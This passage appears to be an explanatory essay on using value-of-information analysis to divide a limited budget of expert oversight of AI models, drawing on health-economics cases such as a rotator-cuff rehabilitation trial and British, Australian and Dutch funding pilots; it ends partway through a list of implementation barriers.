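# Allocating a limited human oversight budget with value-of-information analysis

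## Expert oversight as a scarce resource, and how information is valued

Value-of-information (VOI) analysis estimates the value of a piece of evidence before anyone collects it. This value is how much having the evidence is expected to improve a decision. The method is part of decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and health economists have used it since the late 1990s to rank proposals for medical research.

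AI laboratories, like research funders, have to divide a limited budget. Their models produce far more behaviour than experts such as virologists, security engineers and experienced programmers have time to check. A laboratory's oversight budget is the fixed amount of expert time or money it has for judging, testing and correcting an AI system. Value-of-information (VOI) analysis is one way to calculate how to divide that budget. The calculation takes effort and needs numbers that laboratories often lack, so it is worth doing only if its results are sufficiently better than those of rules that take a minute to apply.

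### What an oversight budget buys

Expert feedback here means any expert judgement that the budget covers. Much of it goes into training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations, which experts write or correct. In the later reinforcement-learning (RL) stage, the model learns from comparisons or rewards. An expert picks the better of two answers to the same question, and developers commonly use many such choices to train a second model that scores answers automatically. Experts also supply labels, short verdicts such as "correct" or "unsafe", which developers use both to train a model and to measure how often it goes wrong.

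Before release, specialists run adversarial tests, in which they try to get dangerous help out of the model or break its safeguards. Laboratories organise much of this testing by risk domain, a class of severe harm that they test for separately. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattack, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over the model. Outside testers contributed to the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation assessments. Laboratories use such tests to compare the model with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards.

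Once the model is in use, experts review what it does. For example, an engineer reads the code it has written, or an analyst looks into an account that a monitoring system has flagged.

An adversarial test provides information that helps someone decide whether to release a model, but it doesn't change the model. Training on a demonstration does change the model, and most of the demonstration's value comes from the better answers that follow. Value-of-information analysis therefore applies directly to tests but only indirectly to demonstrations, for instance when a laboratory wants to know whether a trial batch would help it choose which training data to buy next.

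### Why experts are the constraint

AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) now do more work inside the laboratories than the available people can check. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of labour for every human workday. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and these jobs take expert time.

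The agents' performance also varies by task, which matters when dividing up experts' time. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that by November the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a trained model. Experts would probably find many more errors per hour by reviewing the inference coding than by reviewing the training-run checks.

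According to a widely circulated figure from Google DeepMind, about 88% of its code changes still needed a human. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that AI was making 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes by September. But only 11.9% of pull requests, the bundles of changes that engineers submit for merging, counted as fully autonomous, meaning that they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The remaining 88.1% is a loose measure of how scarce oversight is, because it groups changes that took three short prompts with changes that an engineer largely rewrote, and because it measures how often people instructed the AI rather than how much they checked its work.

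Better evidence comes from ordinary software firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises a November 2026 paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who followed 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Because the firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare each firm before and after adoption. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, but finished work, measured by resolved items in the firms' task trackers, rose by only 13.7%, a result they call borderline. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1%. Firms moved people from coding to review to meet the load, and labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Reported bugs did not change significantly, so reviewers seem to have coped by reading for longer rather than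 by approving changes with less scrutiny.

A firm cannot quickly fix such a shortage by spending more money, because people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, and that familiarity cannot be hired from outside. AI reviewers may ease the shortage in time, but people still did most of the reviewing even though 79.1% of the firms had already adopted AI review tools. In Chen and Stratton's five-year simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. Woodruff infers that managers will feel pressure to make review look faster by approving more changes automatically, whether or not anyone understands them. The firms in the sample pay for software that analyses their own engineering, so they may be more disciplined than most. The findings show how rising output affects expert review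 of code, but they do not measure the time of virologists or weapons specialists.

### Three questions and the usual answers

A laboratory with a fixed oversight budget must divide it among tasks, risk domains and training stages. It must decide how many hours experts spend checking a model's medical answers and how many they spend on its contracts or code. It must also choose between, say, another week of testing for biological risks and another week on cyberattack, and between collecting demonstrations for SFT and comparisons for the RL stage. These choices interact, because a biologist who spends March writing demonstrations cannot also spend it attacking the model.

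Most organisations allocate expert oversight without a formal model, for good reasons. An equal split, which gives every task or domain the same hours, is easy to work out, and nobody can accuse it of favouritism. It is hard to improve on when a laboratory has no basis for distinguishing between tasks or domains, but otherwise it ignores what the laboratory knows about them.

Other organisations allocate most of the budget to the areas with the highest stakes, starting with the domain that has the worst imaginable outcome. Others allocate it where uncertainty is greatest. One version of this in machine learning is called uncertainty sampling, in which engineers send human labellers the items for which the model's predictions are least certain.

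Another method is expert judgement, where experienced people discuss the matter and decide. They can draw on knowledge that isn't recorded in any spreadsheet, but an outsider will find it hard to work out why biology got 200 hours and not 100. In practice, laboratories combine judgement with an assessment of the stakes. In its safety report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind describes choosing scenarios for weapons misuse using published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' opinions. It calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain, but holds that they can still help to rank the scenarios.

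A ranking of harms is only part of what a VOI calculation needs, because it leaves out the chance that an expert's finding would change what the laboratory does.

### From Raiffa and Schlaifer to Claxton

The statistical theory goes back to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School. They used Bayesian methods, which represent someone's beliefs before new evidence as a probability distribution, called the prior, and revise it when the evidence arrives. For each result a proposed study might produce, they worked out in advance what the decision-maker would believe and which option would then look best. They then averaged over the possible results to calculate the study's worth before it began.

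Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, applied this reasoning to the choice of medical treatments in a 1999 paper, *The Irrelevance of Inference*. He argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit on present evidence, even if its advantage does not meet the test of statistical significance that regulators and researchers were used to applying. The service should consider uncertainty when it decides whether to pay for more research.

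Suppose a new treatment has an expected advantage of £200 per patient but a 30% chance of being worse than the old one. A decision-maker who required statistical significance would keep the old treatment. By Claxton's argument, keeping it costs an expected £200 for every patient treated in the meantime. The 30% chance that the new treatment is worse may still justify a trial.

Net benefit, in this literature, means the benefits of an option minus its costs and harms on one scale. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, write it as

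NB = λY − C

where Y is the health gained, C is the cost and λ is the amount a decision-maker will pay for one unit of health. They cite a figure of around £20,000 to £30,000 that NICE, the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, uses for a year of life in good health. A treatment that adds a tenth of such a year for £1,500 has a net benefit of £500 at the lower rate. An AI laboratory has to find its own exchange rate between, say, a week's delay and a prevented misuse, and much of the difficulty in carrying the method across lies there.

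Claxton's rule also rests on conditions that do not always hold. It assumes a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares about the average outcome and gives no extra weight to bad surprises, and it works best when the decision is easy to reverse. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) discusses treatments that require spending nobody can recover, such as on new buildings. In those cases it can be right to offer even a treatment that looks cost-effective only to patients in a study until the results come in, although this denies it to everyone else. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is in a similar position because it cannot take them back.

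### Four measures of what information is worth

In all the measures, *a* is an option, θ is everything uncertain that bears on the choice, and NB(a, θ) is the net benefit of that option given θ. E is the average over current beliefs, and maxₐ is the highest value across options. The best choice available today has an expected net benefit of maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)], and every measure compares a better-informed choice with this baseline.

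The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding:

EVPI = E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

The two terms differ only in whether the decision-maker learns the truth before picking an option (left) or after (right). No study can be worth more than the EVPI, which makes it an easy screen. If the EVPI is less than the cost of the smallest useful study, the analysis can stop.

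The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from removing uncertainty about one input, or one group of inputs, written φ:

EVPPI = E[maxₐ E(NB(a, θ) | φ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

The inner average is over whatever remains unknown once φ is known. This measure shows where research could matter, but not how much any real study would achieve.

For that there is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), the expected gain from a particular study of a particular size. If X stands for the results it might produce,

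EVSI = E[maxₐ E(NB(a, θ) | X)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

The expected net benefit of sampling is the EVSI minus the cost of the study. Fenwick and colleagues count the benefit that participants forgo by taking part as part of that cost. When net benefit is calculated per person, Jackson and colleagues multiply it by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in the future. This number is uncertain and can affect the result more than any other input. Analysts usually compute the averages by simulation, though a short formula exists for normally distributed uncertainty.

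EVPI, EVPPI and EVSI can never be negative, because a decision-maker who reasons correctly can always ignore the information. The expected net benefit of sampling, which is EVSI minus the study's cost, is negative when the study costs more than its information is expected to be worth.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory can release a model in full or with restrictions, and it estimates a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw. Net benefits are in thousands of dollars.

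| Option | Model sound (90%) | Model flawed (10%) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in full | 100 | −200 | 70 |
| Release with restrictions | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Given its current beliefs, the laboratory should release the model in full, which has an expected value of 70. With perfect information, it would release a sound model in full and restrict a flawed one, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 91 − 70 = 21, or $21,000.

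Suppose experts offer a test that catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It flags 17% of all models, and a flagged model has a 47% chance of being flawed, which is high enough to make restriction the better choice. The test raises the expected net benefit by $8,700, to $78,700, and this increase is its EVSI. If the test costs $3,000, the expected net benefit of sampling is $5,700.

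### Information that cannot change a decision

Suppose the experts are less accurate, and their test catches 40% of flawed models while wrongly flagging 20% of sound ones. A flag now nearly doubles the estimated chance of a flaw, from 10% to 18%. But the laboratory in the example should restrict its model only when that chance exceeds 30%, so it would release the model in full after either result. The EVSI is therefore zero, and the laboratory should not pay for the test.

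Information that cannot change a decision has no decision value, however uncertain or important its subject. This follows from the formulas, because if the same option is best whatever the study finds, the two terms in the EVSI are equal and their difference is zero.

The value of information depends more on how close a decision-maker is to switching options than on how uncertain they are, so sending experts where uncertainty is greatest can misallocate them. In the example, uncertainty about the flaw peaks when its probability is 50%, and the EVPI there is 45. At 30%, where the laboratory is indifferent between its two options, the EVPI is higher, at 63.

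The next table shows how the rule of following the stakes also goes wrong. It keeps the 10% chance of a flaw and the better of the two tests, and changes only the damage from fully releasing a flawed model.

| Net benefit of releasing a flawed model in full | Best choice without a test | EVPI | EVSI of the better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | Release in full | 21 | 8.7 |
| −2,000 | Restrict | 81 | 32.7 |
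| −20,000 | Restrict | 81 | 0 |

Making the harm ten times worse raises the value of information. Making it ten times worse again adds nothing to the EVPI, because the laboratory is already restricting the model and learning the truth could only let it lift restrictions that prove unnecessary. The test also becomes worthless. A clean result still leaves a 2.4% chance of a flaw, and with harm this large the laboratory would keep its restrictions. The test would have to catch more than about 96% of flawed models before a clean result could justify full release. In this situation, a few more hours of ordinary testing may have no value, and the money might do more good if spent on a much better test or on the safeguards themselves.

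This analysis depends on the list of options, and a careless list is the easiest way to misuse the principle. If a flag would lead engineers to find and repair the flaw, then repair is a third option, and leaving it out undervalues the test. Later decisions also count, since a result that changes nothing about this release may well change how the laboratory trains its next model. Claiming that some piece of oversight has no value means claiming that nobody, now or later, would act differently because of it, which is a strong claim to make about testing a system that its makers only partly understand.

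Sometimes a laboratory has no particular decision to make and just wants to know how often its model fails. Jackson and colleagues fit such cases into the same framework by treating the choice of which estimate to report as the decision. The benefit of a study is then the expected reduction in variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The Neyman rule, a formula for dividing a sample to keep total error small, has the same aim. Aiming for low variance takes much less work, because the analyst no longer has to assign a value to harm or list the options. The drawback is that precision counts as a benefit even when nobody would act on it.

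## A shoulder-surgery trial valued before it was funded

A full value-of-information analysis needs a model of the decision, and building one for a medical treatment can take weeks or months. Funding panels rarely have that long. *Expected health benefits of additional evidence* (Claxton, Griffin and colleagues, 2013) proposed a shortcut. The analyst estimates how much patients stand to lose, measured in the trial's main outcome, because nobody yet knows which treatment is better. *Rapid assessment of the need for evidence* (Glynn, Gc and colleagues, 2024) calls this Rapid VOI and applies it to a British trial of rehabilitation after surgery on the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder.

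After this surgery, patients normally wear a sling for four weeks. In early patient-directed rehabilitation, they take it off and start moving the arm as soon as they feel able. A research team asked the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main public funder of applied health research in the UK, for £1.8 million to compare the two approaches in 638 patients. Its application included a Rapid VOI analysis, and the NIHR funded the trial. This shows that applicants can do the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the result influenced the panel. The trial's leader, Chris Littlewood, is also an author of the paper, so the applicants were valuing their own proposal.

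### The nine inputs

Rapid VOI uses nine pieces of information, most of which an applicant has to gather anyway.

| Input | Shoulder trial | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Shoulder Pain and Disability Index at 12 weeks, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst) | Sets the unit of value |
| Outcome under current care | None, because a difference in average scores is enough | For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, uncertainty about a common event costs more than uncertainty about a rare one |
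| Relative effectiveness and its uncertainty | −5.5 points, 95% interval −19.8 to 8.7 | Determines the chance of a wrong choice and the size of the loss |
| Patients per year | 9,000 | Value rises in proportion |
| Minimum clinical difference | 0 | Moves the point at which the decision switches, so it can raise or lower the value |
| Cost of the study | £1.8 million | A higher cost means a higher price per point |
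| Duration of the study | 4.5 years | Patients treated before the results come out gain nothing from them |
| Lifetime of the evidence | 20 years | A longer life means more patients benefit |
| Discount rate | 3.5% a year | Gives later patients less weight |

The minimum clinical difference is the improvement in the primary outcome needed to make up for a treatment's drawbacks, such as extra cost or side effects. The applicants expected no such drawbacks from early rehabilitation, so they set the minimum difference to zero.

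Applicants often leave out the uncertainty about a treatment's effectiveness. Glynn (2019), in *Practical Methods to Support Research Prioritisation Decisions*, examined six past proposals to the NIHR and found that none quantified uncertainty about the primary outcome in a usable form. Funders can instead ask experts for estimates, extrapolate from similar patients, or use results from earlier trials as a prior. For a proposal on brain injury, Glynn used a review of 743 publicly funded trials, in which new treatments did slightly better than established ones on average.

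### From a pilot result to £21 per point

The shoulder team had data from a pilot trial of 73 patients. Those given early rehabilitation scored 5.5 points lower on average, meaning less pain and disability, but the 95% interval ran from 19.8 points better to 8.7 points worse. Glynn and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to this interval and used it as the prior. Under this prior, early rehabilitation has a 22% chance of being the worse option.

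They then calculated the loss by simulation. A computer draws a possible true difference from the distribution. If the draw favours early rehabilitation, choosing it loses nothing. If the draw favours the sling, each patient loses the difference, and the computer multiplies that loss by 9,000. Most of the losses are small, with an 8% chance of losing around 10,000 points a year and a less than 1% chance of losing around 210,000. The annual EVPI is the average loss over all the draws, including the 78% with no loss, and comes to 8,584 points.

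The team did this with RANE (Rapid Assessment of the Need for Evidence), a free online tool hosted by the University of York. The user describes the outcome, then enters the range of possible effects and the details of the proposed study. The tool also handles yes-or-no outcomes and survival times.

With only two options and a normally distributed difference between them, there is no need to simulate. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, point out that this case has an exact solution:

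EVPI = s × L(|m|/s), where L(z) = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))

Here m is the expected difference in net benefit between the two options, and s is the standard deviation of that difference, which measures how uncertain it is. The ratio z = |m|/s is the number of standard deviations between the current estimate and the point of indifference. The symbol φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The function L is called the unit normal loss.

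A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so s = 28.5/3.92 = 7.27 points. With m = −5.5, z is 0.757. The normal curve's height there is 0.300, and the probability of a value above z is 0.225, which is the chance that early rehabilitation is worse. L is therefore 0.300 − 0.757 × 0.225 = 0.130, and the EVPI is 7.27 × 0.130, or about 0.94 points per patient. For 9,000 patients, that is roughly 8,500 points a year, within about 1% of the simulated figure.

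L falls quickly as the evidence becomes more decisive, from 0.399 when the two options look equally good to 0.008 when they are two standard deviations apart. Doubts about the pilot would therefore strengthen the case for the trial. Halving the expected benefit to 2.75 points while keeping the same spread would nearly double the EVPI, to 1.73 points per patient.

The annual figure then has to cover everyone whose treatment the evidence could affect. If I is the number of patients a year, r the discount rate, D the wait for results and T the lifetime of the evidence, the discounted number of patients who benefit is

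N = I × (e^(−rD) − e^(−rT)) / r

With no wait, N is 129,449 over 20 years, and the expected loss from uncertainty is 123,467 points. The 4.5-year wait cuts N to 91,978 and the achievable gain to 87,727 points. Dividing £1.8 million by that gain gives about £21 per point.

This price is a best case because it is based on the EVPI. The EVSI of a trial with 638 patients is lower, so the true price per point is higher. A panel also cannot easily compare £21 per shoulder point with £40,000 per death avoided, for example. Glynn and colleagues estimate that avoiding one point adds 0.00471 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). At £21 per point, the trial costs about £4,500 per QALY. Glynn cites evidence that the health service gains a QALY for roughly every £15,000 it spends elsewhere. By that standard, the trial would be worth its cost even if it delivered only 30% of the value of perfect information.

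The price would have been lower still if early rehabilitation had drawbacks. When Glynn and colleagues raised the minimum clinical difference, the gain from research rose from 87,727 points to 249,555 at a difference of six points, then fell to 112,250 at ten. The gain peaks between five and six because a drawback worth 5.5 points would cancel the expected benefit and leave the two options tied. The value of research therefore falls only once the required difference passes 5.5 points, whereas Claxton and colleagues had expected a larger required difference to reduce it, since large differences are less likely to turn up.

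### Research or immediate adoption

The health service could also have adopted early rehabilitation straight away. On the pilot's evidence, switching all 9,000 patients would save an expected 49,500 points a year, almost six times the annual value of perfect information. Claxton and colleagues separate this value of implementation from the value of evidence. They argue that a funder should not pay for a trial just to persuade doctors of what existing evidence suggests, because incentives or better publicity may achieve the same thing without using up research capacity.

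The history of corticosteroids for head injury shows the risk of adopting a treatment early. Before a large trial called CRASH, 19 smaller trials together suggested a 75% chance that these drugs saved lives. Glynn reports that giving them to all 8,800 British patients a year would have averted an expected 168 deaths annually, while perfect information would have averted only 39 more. CRASH then found that the drugs increased the risk of death. Adoption could still have been the right choice on the earlier evidence, which left a 25% chance that the drugs did not save lives. But new practices can be hard to reverse, and once a treatment is in general use, researchers may no longer be able to run the trial. Glynn and colleagues assume that shoulder patients will keep getting standard rehabilitation until the results arrive.

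### How long the evidence lasts

The 20-year lifetime is an assumption, and Glynn and colleagues say they have no data on how fast shoulder rehabilitation changes. The trial's protocol, *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of individualised (early) patient-directed rehabilitation*, offers some support, since it describes a field that has made no progress in over 20 years. That is weak grounds for a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the lifetime. The next table recalculates N for other lifetimes, with everything else unchanged.

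| Lifetime of the evidence | Patients who benefit, discounted | Most points avoided | Cost per point | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3,800 | 3,600 | £495 | £105,000 |
| 10 years | 38,500 | 36,700 | £49 | £10,400 |
| 15 years | 67,600 | 64,400 | £28 | £5,900 |
| 20 years | 92,000 | 87,700 | £21 | £4,500 |
| 30 years | 129,700 | 123,700 | £15 | £3,200 |

Halving the evidence's lifetime from 20 years to 10 more than doubles the price, because the wait for results stays at 4.5 years. With a five-year lifetime, doctors would have only six months to use the findings. At £15,000 per QALY, the trial breaks even if its evidence lasts a little over eight years, assuming it removes all the uncertainty. A panel could more easily discuss whether eight years is realistic than defend an exact forecast of 20.

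If the trial reported two years sooner, the achievable gain would rise by about 15,000 points, or 17%. A smaller, faster study might therefore be worth more than a larger one, even though it would leave more uncertainty.

Evidence can go out of date when a better treatment arrives, understanding of the disease changes, or another study answers the question first. Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008), in *The Half-Life of Truth*, argue that analysts get more appropriate estimates by modelling such changes explicitly. Rapid VOI represents them with a single number, so its users should at least try several values.

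### What each simplification gives up

Glynn and colleagues place rapid VOI on a spectrum of methods ordered by complexity. At the complex end, a full decision model simulates patients through the course of their disease and adds up their costs and QALYs, with a probability distribution for every uncertain input. It can show which uncertainty matters most. For example, it could estimate the value of finding out whether early movement causes more repaired tendons to tear again years later.

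Analysts can save time by reducing the disease to a few states, as one group did for American cancer trials. Such models still include costs and survival, but they lose detail about the course of the illness, and other diseases need their own models. Analysts can also skip the disease model and use individual patient records from an earlier trial. This works only if the trial compared all the relevant treatments and recorded everything that matters to the decision, and often no such trial exists.

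Rapid VOI needs less data than either and takes only days, but it counts only uncertainty about the primary outcome. Side effects and costs enter through the minimum clinical difference, which is a fixed number, so the method assigns no value to learning more about them. In the shoulder trial, it would leave out the value of learning about later tears.

The simplest method is the narrative approach, in which a panel talks through the inputs. It requires almost no resources and can still catch a proposal whose results would arrive too late to be useful. But it gives the panel no sense of scale, so they can't tell whether a large patient population makes up for a long wait, or by how much.

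Glynn argues that critics should compare Rapid VOI with the panel's usual discussion rather than with a full model, which most panels will never have. This fairly answers the charge that the method is crude, but leaves open whether panels choose better when they have its estimate. Glynn also responds to the worry that applicants will pick flattering inputs, arguing that they can already make flattering assumptions in prose, where these are harder to spot.

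A team can also use different methods at different stages. The shoulder researchers used Rapid VOI when they applied for funding. According to the *Protocol for the economic evaluation of individualised (early) patient-directed rehabilitation*, they will build a fuller model from the trial's results to decide whether further research is worthwhile.

### The same inputs for a test of an AI model

The arithmetic works for any outcome that analysts can count. For example, the *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* applies the same kind of calculation to 53 ways of recruiting people to trials and 51 ways of keeping them enrolled, and measures value in participants instead of health.

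Suppose an AI laboratory is deciding whether to replace a model's safeguard against misuse with a new one, and can first pay experts to attack both. Each of the nine inputs used to value the shoulder-surgery trial has a counterpart in this decision.

| Input | Counterpart for the AI test | How easily the laboratory can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Harmful answers per 1,000 attempts at misuse | Easy to count, but the count may be a poor guide to real harm |
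| Outcome under current care | Failure rate of the current safeguard | Logs show common failures but few of the rare ones |
| Relative effectiveness and its uncertainty | Expected difference between the safeguards, with an interval | A small pilot is enough for common failures, but rare ones need expert estimates |
| Patients per year | Attempts at misuse per year | Monitoring gives a rough count for a model in use; a new model needs a forecast |
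| Minimum clinical difference | Reduction in harm that would justify extra refusals, delay and cost | Hard, because it needs an exchange rate between harm and usefulness |
| Cost of the study | Expert time and computing, plus the other work those experts would have done | Easy, except for the value of the other work |
| Duration of the study | Weeks until the experts report | Easy |
| Lifetime of the evidence | Time until a new model or a new kind of attack makes the result out of date | Hard, though the laboratory partly controls it |
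| Discount rate | The same | Easy, and it barely matters over a few months |

Relative effectiveness is hardest to estimate where the stakes are highest. A pilot with a few hundred attempts may produce no severe failures under either safeguard, leaving the analyst with no useful interval. The normal formula also fits poorly when a harm is very unlikely but enormous, because the possible losses are lopsided. Multiplying by the number of attempts treats every attempt as equally serious, although one capable attacker may matter more than thousands of curious users.

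Evidence about a model is short-lived because laboratories may replace the model within months. Discounting hardly matters over such periods, and if use is steady, the share of use that can benefit from a test is 1 − D/T. If a model stays in service for 26 weeks, a six-week test can improve decisions for 77% of its use, but a 12-week test for only 54%. The laboratory could hold back the model until the test is finished, but the test's cost would then include the benefits lost by delaying release.

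However, some findings still apply after the model is replaced. Suppose the six-week test has a 50% chance of still being valid for a successor that also stays in service for 26 weeks. The expected period of usefulness then rises from 20 weeks to 33, which makes the test worth about two-thirds more. A laboratory therefore has more reason to spend expert time on safeguards it plans to keep from one model to the next than on a weakness that retraining will probably remove.

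## Attempts to make the method routine in Britain, the Netherlands and Australia

The shoulder team valued only its own trial. A funder that used the method routinely would need estimates for many proposals before each panel met. Health economists tried this with two British agencies in the early 2000s, long before Rapid VOI existed.

### The British pilots

The first pilot was for the NHS Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which commissions studies of treatments and screening tests. Its expert panels rank possible topics using short summaries of each clinical problem and the existing evidence. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues gave the panels VOI analyses as well in the rounds of September 2002 and February 2003 (*A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, 2004). They wanted to show what the method could contribute, whether analysts could finish in time and what wider use would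 cost.

The panels received analyses of manual therapy for asthma, manual therapy for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and screening for age-related macular degeneration, which damages sight. A separate strategy group received a fourth analysis, on low-dose antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections. None of the topics met all the team's criteria for a good case study, but the analysts built a decision model for each one, put probability distributions on its inputs and calculated what further research could be worth, overall and for particular inputs.

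Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over 10 to 12 weeks because some evidence was slow to arrive. All four met the programme's deadlines. Claxton and colleagues suggested that the programme start by analysing only some of its topics. They also recommended training panel members, consulting clinical experts while analysts were still defining the problem, and carefully evaluating any wider use.

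The second pilot was for NICE, whose assessors had already built models to judge whether treatments were cost-effective. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, could therefore reanalyse existing work for their six case studies. Five came with a suitable model, and for the sixth, screening for macular degeneration, they used one built for the HTA programme. NICE had the results about five weeks after approving the projects. The people who had written the original assessments did the analyses, which suggests that any team able to build such a model could also do the VOI analysis.

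The EVPI ranged from £2.8 million to £865 million. The lowest figure was for liquid-based cytology, a way of preparing cervical samples, and the team concluded that the research NICE had recommended was not a priority. The highest was for clopidogrel and dipyridamole, drugs that prevent blood clots, in stroke patients. The order would stay the same even if both estimates were wrong by a factor of ten. A crude calculation is enough to separate cases this far apart, but not to rank two proposals whose values are close.

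The results also depended on which treatments the analysts compared. Leaving out an alternative might not change NICE's advice on which treatment to use, but it could greatly change the value of further research. The pilot team tested this by adding clopidogrel to a comparison of other drugs for acute coronary syndromes, which include heart attacks.

The NICE team described two ways to adopt the method without recommending either. NICE could include VOI in every assessment, so that its committee would consider the use of a treatment and the need for research together. Or it could commission VOI later, for selected research recommendations. The second way would put less strain on the few people who could do the analysis, but NICE might fail to select some valuable questions. The team thought NICE could begin with selected recommendations and move to routine analysis as more people learned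 the method.

Neither agency made VOI routine. NICE's 2004 methods guide required probabilistic analysis, which supplies most of what a VOI calculation needs, but mentioned VOI only as a possible source of information on research needs. Andronis (2015), in *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting*, reported that funders' formal processes still did not use it a decade after the pilots. Fleurence and Selby concluded the same about research funders generally in *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization* (2020), which introduced two reports on VOI from a task force of ISPOR, the main professional society for health economics. In Britain, the UK NSC, the committee that advises on national screening, does describe VOI in its guide *Disease clinical effectiveness and cost effectiveness modelling* as a way to value new data on specific inputs when discussing research priorities.

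### An Australian portfolio

Australian researchers applied the method to a group of interventions that one health system could adopt. Haitham Tuffaha, then at Griffith University in Queensland, led an analysis of four interventions that a national research centre had studied. The analysis found all four cost-effective on current evidence, but the evidence was much firmer for some than for others. An article by the Sax Institute, which represents Australian health research groups, reports these verdicts:

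| Intervention | Verdict | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing intravenous catheters only when there is a clinical reason, instead of on a schedule | Adopt; more research has no benefit | A$5 million a year for Queensland Health |
| Nutritional support to prevent pressure ulcers in hospital | Adopt now; more research has some value | About A$10 million a year in Queensland |
| Tissue adhesive to hold catheters in place | Do more research before adopting | Not given |
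| Negative-pressure dressings after caesarean sections | Not given separately | Not given |

A list ordered only by research value would not show the difference between the first two verdicts and the third. Nutritional support still had some research value, but waiting three years for a trial before adopting it would have lost Queensland about A$30 million in expected savings. The adhesive was also the best choice on current evidence, but Tuffaha's team judged that a trial was worth waiting for.

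The team then used VOI to design such a trial. *Value of information analysis optimizing future trial design from a pilot study* started from a small trial of four ways to secure a catheter. An ordinary sample-size calculation gives the number of patients needed to detect a chosen difference. VOI also helps decide which devices to include and how long to follow patients, by looking for the design with the highest expected value after costs.

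According to a Sax Institute article, some Queensland hospitals were piloting the new catheter policy, and international guidelines had cited the research. This is more practical influence than has been documented for the British pilots. But the article is part of a series promoting the institute's members, and the savings it reports are forecasts. The hospitals may have been responding to the clinical trials rather than to the VOI analysis.

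Tuffaha later applied the method to grant applications. *A pilot study to prospectively estimate the health and economic return* (Tuffaha, 2022) took its inputs from a real application for a sepsis trial called ARISE: Fluids, then varied them to see how much the estimate changed. *A framework to prioritise health research proposals for funding* fits the calculation into a funder's normal process. Staff first screen applications for eligibility, and reviewers judge their scientific merit. Analysts then estimate the return on the shortlisted proposals and rank them before the funder chooses. This saves analysts from valuing proposals that reviewers would reject anyway, but a valuable proposal that scores badly on merit never reaches them.

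Supporters of this work point out that Australia already weighs costs against benefits when deciding which medicines to subsidise. InSight+'s *Setting MRFF priorities*, an article on the Medical Research Future Fund, calls for the same scrutiny of research spending. It warns that even a study of a high-burden disease can cost more than it is worth.

### From Dutch breast screening to a Dutch requirement

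Between 2006 and 2012, the Netherlands ran a scheme that paid for expensive hospital drugs for four years while researchers gathered data on them. *Conditional financing in health technology assessment practice* reviewed 11 cases at the end of their four years. The data were sufficient to answer only 15 of the 22 research questions posed at the start. The national health care institute advised the government to stop paying for two of the drugs and keep paying for the other nine, but it asked for more evidence on six of those nine. A VOI analysis at the start could have shown which questions were worth four years of data collection, though it could not have guaranteed that the researchers would answer them.

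Later, a Dutch team observed analysts trying to use VOI in a real decision. The national breast-screening programme was considering replacing standard digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. For *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making* (2021), Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues attended the steering committee's meetings and met the analysts regularly. They listed barriers to using VOI and checked the list in a workshop with patients, clinicians, regulators, policy advisers, researchers and industry representatives.

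The workshop agreed on five groups of barriers:

- the characteristics of VOI analysis itself
- the attitudes of the people involved
- the skills and knowledge of analysts and policy makers
- how ready the wider system was
- how the organisation put the method into practice.

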